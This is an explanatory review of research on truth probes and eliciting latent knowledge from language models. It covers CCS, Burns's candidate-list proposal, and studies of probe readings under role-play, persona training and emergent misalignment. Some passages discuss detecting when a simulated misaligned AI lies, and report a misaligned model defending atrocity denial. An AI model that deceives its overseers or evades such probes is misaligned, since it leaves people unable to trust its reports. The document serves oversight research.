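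The result is weaker evidence about whether the view belongs to the network or to a persona. All sixteen questions could be eliciting the Assistant's belief, and a model consistently playing Darwin might be just as predictable. An experimenter could check by repeating the test with the model in several roles. Finding the same z in every role would support a shared view, while finding a different, coherent z for each role would support the persona view.

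Probe-builders could also use the estimates of z as a substitute for the missing answer key, by training a probe to predict them from the activations. The probe would then learn to predict what the model acts as if it believes. This would not solve the problem that motivated truth probes, because if a model lied in the same way in all sixteen answers, z would describe the lie.

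## Could the model's own view be picked out from a short list of candidates?

Researchers could in principle pick out the model's own view if the list of candidates was short and included that view, and if the other candidates gave different answers to questions that someone can check. In December 2022, Burns suggested that this would be possible with future models. Critics expect many more candidates, including some that differ from the model's own view only on questions whose answers nobody knows. Later attempts to count truth-like features haven't resolved this disagreement, because they counted directions in the activations without establishing whose view each direction represents.

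### Burns's proposal

Burns made the proposal in a forum post about the CCS paper. He had in mind a future language model that knows things no person knows. Such a model would still be predicting human text, so it would probably represent what a person would say as well as what is true, and CCS might find either. Burns thought researchers could still identify the model's own view if four hypotheses held:

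1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can list them by finding one, then searching for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true.
4. Choosing that feature takes only a few more bits of information (answers to yes-or-no questions), which researchers can get without labels.

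The argument for a short list is that a model would routinely compute only the views that are often useful. On almost any question, it helps to work out whether an answer is true and whether a person would believe it. A model would work out whether Bill Gates would believe it only if the prompt called for it, since that is rarely useful. This fits the stories about characters and drinks, in which the network assembled a character's belief when a question required it.

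The argument that the truth would be on the list is less direct, because no human author could supply answers that no human knows. Burns imagined a prompt containing a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by its correct answer. A model that knew the answers should continue the series correctly, and representing the truth would help it do so. He put the chance that future models would represent the truth this way at about 75–80%, but most of that probability came from cases where researchers had to prompt the model suitably or adjust its training. He also guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more. If he was right, experiments on those models couldn't test the most important part of his proposal.

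Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits of information at the end, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought most of the problem would be solved even if it took ten bits to choose among 1,024 candidates.

### Telling the candidates apart without labels

Suppose the list contains only what a human would say and what the model takes to be true. Burns's confidence test uses questions that only a superhuman model could answer, such as whether an untested molecule binds to a certain protein. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should be close to 0.5, while the feature for the model's own view should be close to 0 or 1.

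A commenter objected that a simulated human could be confident and wrong, for example when people think they have all the relevant information but someone is deceiving them. Burns replied that the experimenter can choose questions on which people have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work. Once the test has identified the right feature, researchers can also read that feature on questions where people are confidently mistaken.

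The test assumes that a probe's confidence indicates knowledge. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixture of solutions to maths problems and political claims that have no factual answer, and applied several probing and prompting methods. A good method would have given the political claims intermediate scores, but many of the methods were at least as confident about politics as about maths. Some had only learned to distinguish the two subjects, and one prompting method came to classify every politically liberal answer as correct. This isn't quite Burns's test, because people hold confident opinions about politics and none about an untested molecule, but it suggests that a confident probe hasn't necessarily found knowledge.

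Burns also considered a third candidate, which is what a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developers') would say. The confidence test wouldn't help here, because a simulated AI of this kind could know as much as the model does. For this case, Burns sketched a test for lying. If one candidate is the truth and the other is the misaligned AI's answer, they disagree exactly where the simulated AI lies. Burns supposed that lying has to be deliberate, so the activations behind the simulated AI's answers should indicate when it is lying.

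For example, suppose candidates A and B disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions. The experimenter trains one probe to identify those 50 questions using the activations behind A, and another using the activations behind B. If the probe for B does much better, B is the liar. Burns left out many details. The hardest may be how to separate the activations behind A from those behind B, since the same network computes both.

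Another commenter proposed testing for consistency under inference. A candidate that accepts P and "if P, then Q" should also accept Q. Keeping beliefs consistent takes computation, and a model probably uses less of it on an imaginary speaker's beliefs than on its own. The test might therefore expose a carelessly simulated speaker, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to represent other agents' knowledge in ways that satisfy many of the same consistency properties.

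### How long would the list be?

In a 2022 blog review of the CCS paper, Huben expected hundreds of candidates. A model that is good at role-play can represent many human viewpoints, such as an anarcho-syndicalist's or a mainstream liberal's, and a superhuman model could have a superhuman version of each. These versions would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own view might have a stronger signal than the others, but he wanted experimental evidence.

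The Bill Gates example is a good reply to Huben. A model that can play an anarcho-syndicalist when asked doesn't have to represent an anarcho-syndicalist's opinion of every statement it reads. If researchers use prompts that don't call for any particular viewpoint, most of Huben's candidates may never appear.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model's own view might not appear under every prompt. In their experiments, the prompt strongly affected which feature a probe found. A list of candidates based on one plain prompt might be short because it omits the model's own view. Researchers could combine lists from many prompts, but that would bring back the viewpoints they had hoped to avoid.

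#### Features and directions

The search could also produce a long list of candidates. The consistency loss can't prevent this because, as Farquhar and colleagues write, it is "compatible with arbitrary patterns". A commenter on Burns's post showed how the activations could also fail to prevent it.

Suppose a network has a separate activation for each of three facts. The activation is +1 when a text asserts the fact, −1 when it denies the fact, and 0 when it is about something else. A probe with weights of +1 or −1 will give opposite scores to each fact and its denial, whichever signs the weights have. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the signs, and each gives a consistent set of opinions about the three facts, but only one set is right about all three.

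The commenter thought this encoding was unlikely for single facts but expected networks to do something similar with groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. Ten groups would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, and one labelled question from each group would determine all ten signs. But if one group contained only questions that nobody can answer, two candidates would remain, however many labels came from the other nine.

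Another reader objected that the number of features can't grow exponentially, because a network has a limited number of parameters. The reader estimated that the number grows no faster than d² log d, where d is the length of the network's activation vectors. In GPT-J, d is 4,096 and d² alone is about 17 million, so this limit still allows a very long list of features.

The two also used "feature" differently. The reader meant something the network computes, while the commenter meant any direction with a low loss. Burns's argument for a short list is about what the network computes, but his search would return directions with a low loss. Even if a network computed only ten groups of facts, the search could find a thousand combinations of them.

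#### Would a simple truth stand out?

One commenter was less worried about rival features. They argued that if a network represents truth simply enough for a linear probe to detect, a feature for answers calculated to look true should be more complicated, and stricter consistency checks should rule it out. The commenter added that the same assumption would help supervised methods, which could also favour simple probes. Success would then depend on how simply the network represents truth, not on whether the method uses labels.

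The commenter thought truth would probably be this simple, at least for some time after models surpass people, but was less clear about why that should hold for facts no human knows. The Alice results also suggest that simplicity isn't enough to identify the model's own view, because a linear probe could read Alice's stated opinion too.

### Candidates that both tests would miss

Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that drives a superintelligent agent to simulate other agents, some of them also superintelligent. A network can represent more features than it has activations, so they think it could represent a very large number of these agents. A simulated superhuman scientist would pass the confidence test because it would have firm views on questions that people can't answer, and it would pass the lying test because it would be sincere.

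Their hardest case is a character almost identical to the model but wrong about the point the researchers are checking. This character would be as confident and sincere as the model. A network might represent it because working out what would follow if you were wrong is a useful way to reason.

This objection is weaker if the imagined error changes with the question. If the network imagined being wrong about whatever statement it was reading, the imagined answer would always be the reverse of the model's own, and one labelled question that the model answered correctly would distinguish the two. A near copy is a serious problem only if the network represents the same copy across questions and that copy disagrees with the model on only a few of them. A misaligned agent's representation of a well-aligned counterpart might fit this description, since the two could agree about chemistry but disagree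 about whether a plan is good for people.

Burns could still reply that a network has little reason to represent such a copy all the time. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they have no solid empirical evidence that the list of candidates would be long. They also find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of the agents it simulates. But researchers would then have to identify that difference and search for it, and Farquhar's team could not think of a way to do so.

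### How many labelled questions would it take?

If the tests fail, researchers could use a few labelled questions to choose from the list. Ten would be enough for 1,024 candidates if each question eliminated half of those that remained. But a question can't separate two candidates that answer it the same way, and plausible candidates will agree on most questions.

Suppose two candidates disagree on a share d of all questions. The chance that n randomly chosen questions include at least one disagreement is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

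| Share of questions on which they disagree | Chance that 100 labels separate them | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0% of the questions anyone can label | 0% | no number is enough |

Instead of choosing questions at random, researchers can run both probes on unlabelled questions and label only those where the answers differ. With 1% disagreement, 100 unlabelled questions would contain one useful question on average, and a single correct label would then separate the candidates. The main obstacle is therefore the case in the last row of the table, not the number of labels. If the candidates differ only on questions whose answers nobody knows, no choice of questions helps.

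Using labels to choose a candidate also favours the most accurate one, which may not be the model's own view. That might not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that simulated agents could disagree about important predictions, and that the available answers might not be enough to choose between them.

#### Using the list without choosing

A commenter on Burns's post suggested a way to avoid choosing among the candidates in some safety applications. Researchers checking whether a plan is harmful could reject it if any prominent, consistent candidate classifies it differently from plans that are obviously fine. If the model's own view is on the list, this rule would never approve a plan that is harmful according to that view.

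The rule can produce many false alarms. If each candidate wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, independently of the others, a list of 20 candidates would reject 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of harmless plans, and a list of 1,024 would reject practically all of them. So although the rule removes the need for Burns's final bits, it depends even more on his claim that the list is short.

### Attempts to count truth-like features

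Roger tried to make such a list in March 2023, in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*. He trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be perpendicular to that of the first, and continued until he had 20. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and it was only slightly lower by the twentieth. Combinations of these probes often worked too, so Roger argued that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits. (Including or leaving out each of 20 directions gives about a million combinations.)

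Burns replied that the 20 probes might all be sorting the statements the same way. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries can pass between them. Another of Roger's results supports this. When he removed a single direction, the average difference between the activations for true and false statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

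Another commenter's example shows how both results can hold. In it, 20 activations each record the same opinion with a little noise. A probe could read any one of them and be accurate, so there are 20 perpendicular probes. But they all report the same opinion, and subtracting the average of the 20 activations removes it.

Burns wanted to know how many of the probes were functionally different, which accuracy can't show. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time could disagree on as few as 1% of questions or as many as 17%. Roger also used only datasets on which a supervised probe scored at least 90%, so a character with unusual opinions would have been hard to find there.

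More recent counts vary with the method:

- **Directions that change the answer.** Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, trained sets of perpendicular directions in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. Adding a direction had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and removing it had to make the model answer "No" to true ones, with little effect on unrelated text. Sets of five directions still changed at least 97% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and five was the most they tried. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell to 27%. They treat all the directions in a set as one concept of truth. Some may not concern truth at all, since a direction for answering "Yes" could have the same effects.
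- **Directions that work across subjects.** Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, repeatedly trained a labelled probe on Llama-3.3-70B and removed its direction from the activations. The first five directions were accurate on every kind of truth they used, including definitions, logic and fiction. After removing four of these, they could still find directions that worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance on the others.
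- **How much one direction captures.** Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. On well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a single direction scored 0.94 and a full supervised probe 0.99. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84. The number of directions a probe needs seems to depend on what the model knows and how varied the statements are.

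None of these studies lists the views of different speakers. The five general directions that Ying and colleagues found, for example, classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, so they don't simply track what the model represents as real-world fact. It is also unclear whether the model uses such directions. Shifting the activations along a general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while shifting them along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers.

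A list of candidates made at one layer or with one prompt may not apply at another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions significantly. Researchers following Burns's plan would therefore have to match candidates across layers and prompts before counting them.

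### The odds the 2023 researchers gave

Farquhar and colleagues estimate a more than 95% chance that CCS won't be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't be. These estimates come from a poll of five of the paper's six researchers, taken before any of the later counts except Roger's.

The gap between the two figures leaves room for a better consistency property than the one CCS uses. The researchers named three results that would make them substantially more optimistic:

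- evidence from a network's workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- a loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has found

The last of these matters most for Burns's plan, because choosing from a list is useful only if the list includes the model's own view. The later counts don't test whether it does.

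## Do a model's truth features change when it plays a character?

They can, but not with every role. In one study, Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, took part in conversations where the chatbot claimed to be conscious or divine. Afterwards, a truth probe gave higher scores to the wrong answers to questions on those topics. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe's readings barely changed when Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The two studies used different probes and read different parts of the conversation, which may explain much of the difference in results.

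In the Alice prompts, the character is someone the text describes, so the model could represent her opinion alongside its own. A chatbot playing Darwin writes Darwin's words itself. With Alice, the main risk was that a probe would find the wrong feature. When the model speaks as the character, even the right feature might give a different reading for the same statement. (The line between the two cases isn't sharp, since a base model completing a prompt about Alice may be writing in her voice.)

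### The careful professor

In an early experiment that falls between the two cases, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and asked whether a proposed answer to each was true or false. One version of the prompt began by saying that a Professor Smith had been told to interpret each question literally, research it carefully, avoid falling for common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The wording of these instructions came from the TruthfulQA paper, which had found that it improved models' answers. Another version gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

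On Chinchilla, both versions raised the accuracy of the unsupervised probes, especially PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on T5-11B most methods stayed at chance accuracy with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal interpretation. They also see no principled way to choose the prompt, because finding the one that gives the highest accuracy requires labels.

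Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B. Their results on TruthfulQA varied too much to interpret, and they thought many of its questions were ambiguous, so they relied on CommonClaim, another dataset with many claims designed to mislead. The table gives the accuracy of the probes and of the model's own answers.

| Method | Default prompt | Instructions only | Professor and instructions |
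|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Cluster normalisation changed each unsupervised score by at most one point. It had no distraction to remove because the added text was the same in every prompt.

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature. But the labelled probe was equally accurate under all three prompts, so the prompt may have changed only how prominent the correct answers were. The top principal component was 15 points less accurate than the labelled probe under the default prompt, but only 2 points less accurate with the instructions. However, the labelled probe's equal accuracy doesn't show that the correct answers lay along the same direction under each prompt.

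The added text could have made the answers more prominent by changing the simulated speaker, since a careful professor knows more than the average writer. Or it could have clarified the task. A question about what happens if you break a mirror could be about the superstition or the glass, and the instructions indicate which.

The instructions alone did as well as the professor for the principal component and almost as well for CCS, so naming him added little. That favours clarification, but not decisively, because instructions to be careful also suggest a careful writer. The models' own answers give mixed evidence. A better-informed speaker should answer more accurately, but Mistral-7B became less accurate with the professor, while Llama-3-8B went from 69% to 72% with him and fell to 64% with the instructions alone. Neither team tried the professor without the instructions, or the same instructions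 with a careless student, which would have separated the two explanations better.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer case of a model speaking in a role. They mainly used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, and turned each into a contrast pair, with "Yes" as the assistant's reply in one version and "No" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the reply word.

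They used labels to fit a linear probe for factuality on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To summarise its readings, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the factual one and added up the differences:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(wrong answer)]

For example, if the factual answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores swap, it contributes −3. A negative margin therefore means the wrong answers score higher overall, though not necessarily on every question.

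Lampinen and colleagues tested their first probe on a short conversation in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for false answers, and the model gave two. The probe then scored the wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than the right ones. It may have learned to detect the answer the model should give, which is normally the correct one. The researchers therefore fitted another probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, using the real facts as labels in both, so that it had to recognise correct answers even when the conversation called for false ones.

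They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written them, although it had not. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. In both conversations, the second probe's margin went from positive to negative on questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly the same throughout on generic questions. The change in sign occurred at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality, from about a third of the way through the network.

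The margin might have changed because the replayed replies weren't Gemma's own. To check, the researchers reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and had Gemma generate its own replies. The margin changed in much the same way.

The next table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers, not the probe's.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
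|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

In the role-plays, the probe and Gemma's answers were wrong on the same topics. After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly, and the probe tended to rate the wrong answers as factual. A truth probe is meant to help when a model answers incorrectly, but here it would have given false reassurance.

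The consciousness questions are harder to interpret. One is "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences, and the researchers count "No" as the factual answer. But if Gemma is playing a conscious machine, "Yes" is true of the character, so the probe could be classifying the answer correctly with "you" referring to the character. The chakra conversation avoids this problem to the extent that its questions are about the world, not the speaker.

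The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be more prone to it, although the smallest model may have followed the conversation less well. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they couldn't repeat the main experiment on Qwen3 14B, which was right on 52% of the consciousness questions before any conversation began.

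### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues used characters whose mistakes are historically documented. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they had another language model write 120 statements in each of several categories, including the four below.

| Category | True today? | Would the character accept it? |
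|---|---|---|
| Era-believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s | Yes | No |

The main comparison is between the era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so if a truth probe follows Darwin's opinions, its scores for the era-believed statements should rise towards those of the true statements, while its scores for the era-false statements should not change.

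#### Prompted characters

When prompted to be one of these characters, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. The probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, partly because of the chat format. At one layer, they fell by 1.61 for era-true statements, 1.88 for era-false ones and 0.91 for era-believed ones. The era-believed scores therefore rose by about 1 point relative to the era-false scores, but did not reach the range of true statements. Scores for era-disbelieved truths did not fall significantly more than those for era-true statements.

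Sturgeon and colleagues call this relative gain "protection." Only some of it seems to come from the particular character. In another test on Llama, they introduced each character through 32 biographical questions and answers, without a prompt naming the person, and the gain was 0.88. It was 0.67 with biographical facts about the other characters and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts, so most of the gain appeared even with the wrong biography. On Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, only the right biography produced a gain.

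#### Trained characters

The researchers also trained models to play the characters. The simpler method was to train a model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

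The experiments also included emergent misalignment for comparison, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples (here, bad medical advice) makes it behave badly more generally. The table shows how firmly the Llama models maintained false claims in two tests. In the first, a user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the model answered a new question whose answer depended on the claim.

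| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned as if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

(The first two rows concern era-believed claims, and the last concerns false claims on many subjects.)

The model trained on 300 answers is the clearest example of a model's statements disagreeing with a truth probe. It stayed in character on 98% of identity questions, but its probe readings for era-believed statements rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When challenged, it stood by 65% of era-true claims but only 14% of era-believed ones, and it often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Its behaviour under challenge therefore matched the probe readings better than it matched its own first answers. This match also held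 weakly for individual statements. The model defended about 7% of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Open Character Training changed the readings more than the simpler training did. It moved era-believed statements 0.20 towards true relative to era-false ones, compared with −0.03 for the simpler training at the same layer. The largest shift was in the misaligned model, where readings for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28 on average. Its stubbornness was less specific, since it also defended false claims about ordinary facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

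### What moved: the view, the direction or the speaker?

A change in a probe's reading doesn't show what changed inside the network. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probe's margin on one question is

margin = at + bc

Here t is +1 if the network itself represents the factual answer as right and −1 if it represents it as wrong. Similarly, c is +1 if the current speaker would give the factual answer and −1 if not. The numbers a and b measure how strongly the probe's direction responds to t and c, respectively.

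The model's view could have changed, which would flip t. The direction's meaning could have changed, which would alter a and b. Or the direction could have tracked the current speaker all along, with b larger than a, so that the reading flips when c does.

Easy questions can't distinguish these kinds of probe, just as they couldn't in the original CCS tests. A probe with a = 2 and b = 1 and another with a = 1 and b = 2 both give a margin of 3 if the network and the speaker are both right. If only the network is right, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1.

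#### Evidence that the probe follows the speaker

Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, with Gemma alternating between the two parts. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which part Gemma was playing. It is simpler to conclude that the probe was tracking the view of whichever character was speaking than that the network's own view changed with every message.

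Another test supports this. The researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin on chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero.

Stories changed the readings far less than role-play conversations did. After Gemma appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. A narrator doesn't have to share a character's opinions, so the speaker's view stays the same even though the text is full of false claims.

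Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. The difference between the two is smaller under theories that assign beliefs to a persona, because a new persona would bring a new set of beliefs.

#### Evidence that the direction changed its meaning

A complete reversal of the direction would have flipped the readings on generic questions, but those stayed stable. The direction could still have changed on a single topic, and one result suggests this. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the position just before Gemma's answer and pushed the activations along it. The push made "Yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation, but it made "No" more likely on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. If the direction had always represented the speaker saying yes, the push should have had the same effect in both cases.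 However, the effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation, and this direction was not the one used to measure factuality.

Training can also rotate a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the original probe and a new one fitted to each trained model. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer they used, it was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama and averaged 0.40 for the models with Open Character Training.

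A rotation could make readings from different probes hard to compare, so the researchers applied the original probe to the trained models. Readings for claims denying atrocities rose by 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with the new one, so the rotation doesn't explain that shift. For Open Character Training, the original probe found a relative shift of 0.04, but this became 0.39 when they recalibrated what counted as a typical true or false statement, so much of the apparent loss came from a change of scale. These checks make a change of meaning less likely as the main cause, but they can't show whether the training changed the network's view or gave it a new default speaker who denies atrocities.

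#### Why Darwin's opinions barely registered

The results with historical figures are evidence against the idea that truth probes always track the speaker's beliefs. Darwin would have accepted that the aether exists, but the probe's reading for the aether stayed low when Llama spoke as Darwin. In the simplified formula, b must have been small for this probe.

Differences in how the teams built their probes may explain this. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on the assistant's answers and applied it to the assistant's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements with no speaker and applied it to statements in the user's message, not to anything Darwin had said. They report similar results when the statement was in the model's own turn, but give no separate figures. The topics also differed, and a long conversation may establish a role more firmly than a prompt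 does.

A direct comparison would swap the methods between the two cases. An experimenter could ask the model playing Darwin whether light travels through an aether, then apply a probe trained on answers to the word "Yes" in its reply. They could also put claims about chakras in the user's message and read them with a probe trained on plain statements. If the readings changed with the method, the disagreement would be about probes rather than about which roles a model internalizes.

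Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that, with 95% accuracy, separated statements believed in a given era from statements considered false in that era. This direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which may mean that the network represents what a character would accept separately from what is true. But the two sets came from different instructions, one for superseded theories and the other for claims already known to be false at the time, so the direction might only distinguish old theories from invented facts.

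### What carries over to probes without labels

Both 2026 studies relied mainly on labelled probes. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe learned to ignore opposite day because the labels showed which answers were correct. CCS, which uses no labels, could train on the same mixture of prompts, but the correct answer and the answer the user asked for would both pass its consistency test, so it would tend to find whichever was more prominent.

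Lampinen and colleagues also tested CCS at Gemma's middle layer. They trained 100 probes and kept the 70 that scored at least 90% on new generic questions. Without a conversation, these probes usually did better than chance on questions about consciousness and chakras. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance, much like the labelled probe.

Unlike the labelled probe, many of them also fell below chance after a conversation, even on generic science questions. A general preference for "Yes" can't explain this, because it would give 50% on balanced questions, whereas these probes ranked the wrong answer higher more often than not. The researchers had selected these runs for their accuracy on the same kind of question, so a probe that scored well before a conversation could still do badly after it. Making that selection required labels, so someone without them couldn't have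 done it.

The results for historical figures are less reassuring for unsupervised probes than for labelled ones. Llama's truth direction stayed largely intact under prompting, but a labelled probe had already identified it. An unsupervised probe trained while the model was playing Darwin would have to find that direction among others, possibly including one for what Darwin would accept as true. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether it could.

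## Which methods come closest to separating the model's view from a character's?

In the forum post about their Alice experiments, the 2023 researchers ask anyone who claims to have found a model's knowledge to show that the feature tracks nothing besides knowledge and that it is specific to the model's own knowledge. A probe that detects "Banana" or compares two words fails the first requirement. A probe that tracks what a good doctor would say meets the first but may fail the second, since the knowledge it has found may be only the doctor's.

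The methods that come closest use labeled answers. Probes trained on questions that people can check often keep reporting the correct answer when a model speaks as someone who gets it wrong. This is good evidence that the probes don't just read the model's output. It doesn't show whether they read the model's own view or a character's, because in these experiments a well-informed character would also have given the correct answer.

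### Training a model to err when Bob is present

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt named Alice, and by a rule that is often wrong when it named Bob. They used eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on each of twelve question sets, which gave them 96 "quirky" models.

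For example, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. He thinks a city is the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. For addition problems, he accepts only the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 31 + 24 = 65 and rejects 31 + 24 = 55.

The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned. In a harder test, the researchers trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers and doesn't know when the model's output stops being reliable.

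#### How much the probes recovered

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They then compared this score with a floor and a ceiling:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the harder test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap between them.

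| Method | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

(Difference in means uses labels to find the direction from the average false statement to the average true one.)

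The results behind these averages vary a lot. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemisphere questions but only 40% on science questions. On two sets, about capitals and book authors, the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were too close together for the percentages to mean much.

In the middle layers, logistic regression usually gave the correct answers when Bob was speaking, but in later layers it sometimes matched the model's output instead. The last layer still contained the correct answers. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts could read them there almost as well as in Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). But late in the network, a probe trained only on Alice's prompts can also succeed on them by reading the answer the model is about to give.

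Mallen and colleagues propose choosing a layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They take the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, measured on questions like those it trained on. For instance, if the best layer scores 0.95 and guessing scores 0.5, the improvement is 0.45, so they use the first layer that scores at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.93.

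#### Unsupervised probes did worse when they trained on everything

Compared with the supervised probes, CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to following the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's. But their accuracy on Alice's questions was often low.

For the results in the table, the researchers trained the probes only on prompts that named Alice. Someone who didn't know which prompts to trust would have to train on all of them. When the researchers tried this, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the top principal component. They also used Alice's answers to decide which of the probe's two groups was the true one. An unsupervised probe therefore worked much better when somebody had already picked out the prompts where the model was truthful, which is a kind of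 supervision.

These probes were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral-7B, replacing the single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten styles reduced the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method only fell from 87% to 83%. Putting each statement in a standard frame that asked whether it was factually correct brought CCS back to 52%.

### Has the probe found the model's view or Alice's?

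In the quirky models, the network's own view and Alice's answer coincide wherever the network knows the correct answer. The formula for the role-play probes therefore needs a third term, for Alice:

score = aN + bA + cS

N is +1 if the network would count the statement as true and −1 if not. A and S are defined the same way for Alice and the current speaker. As before, a, b and c are the strengths of the probe's response.

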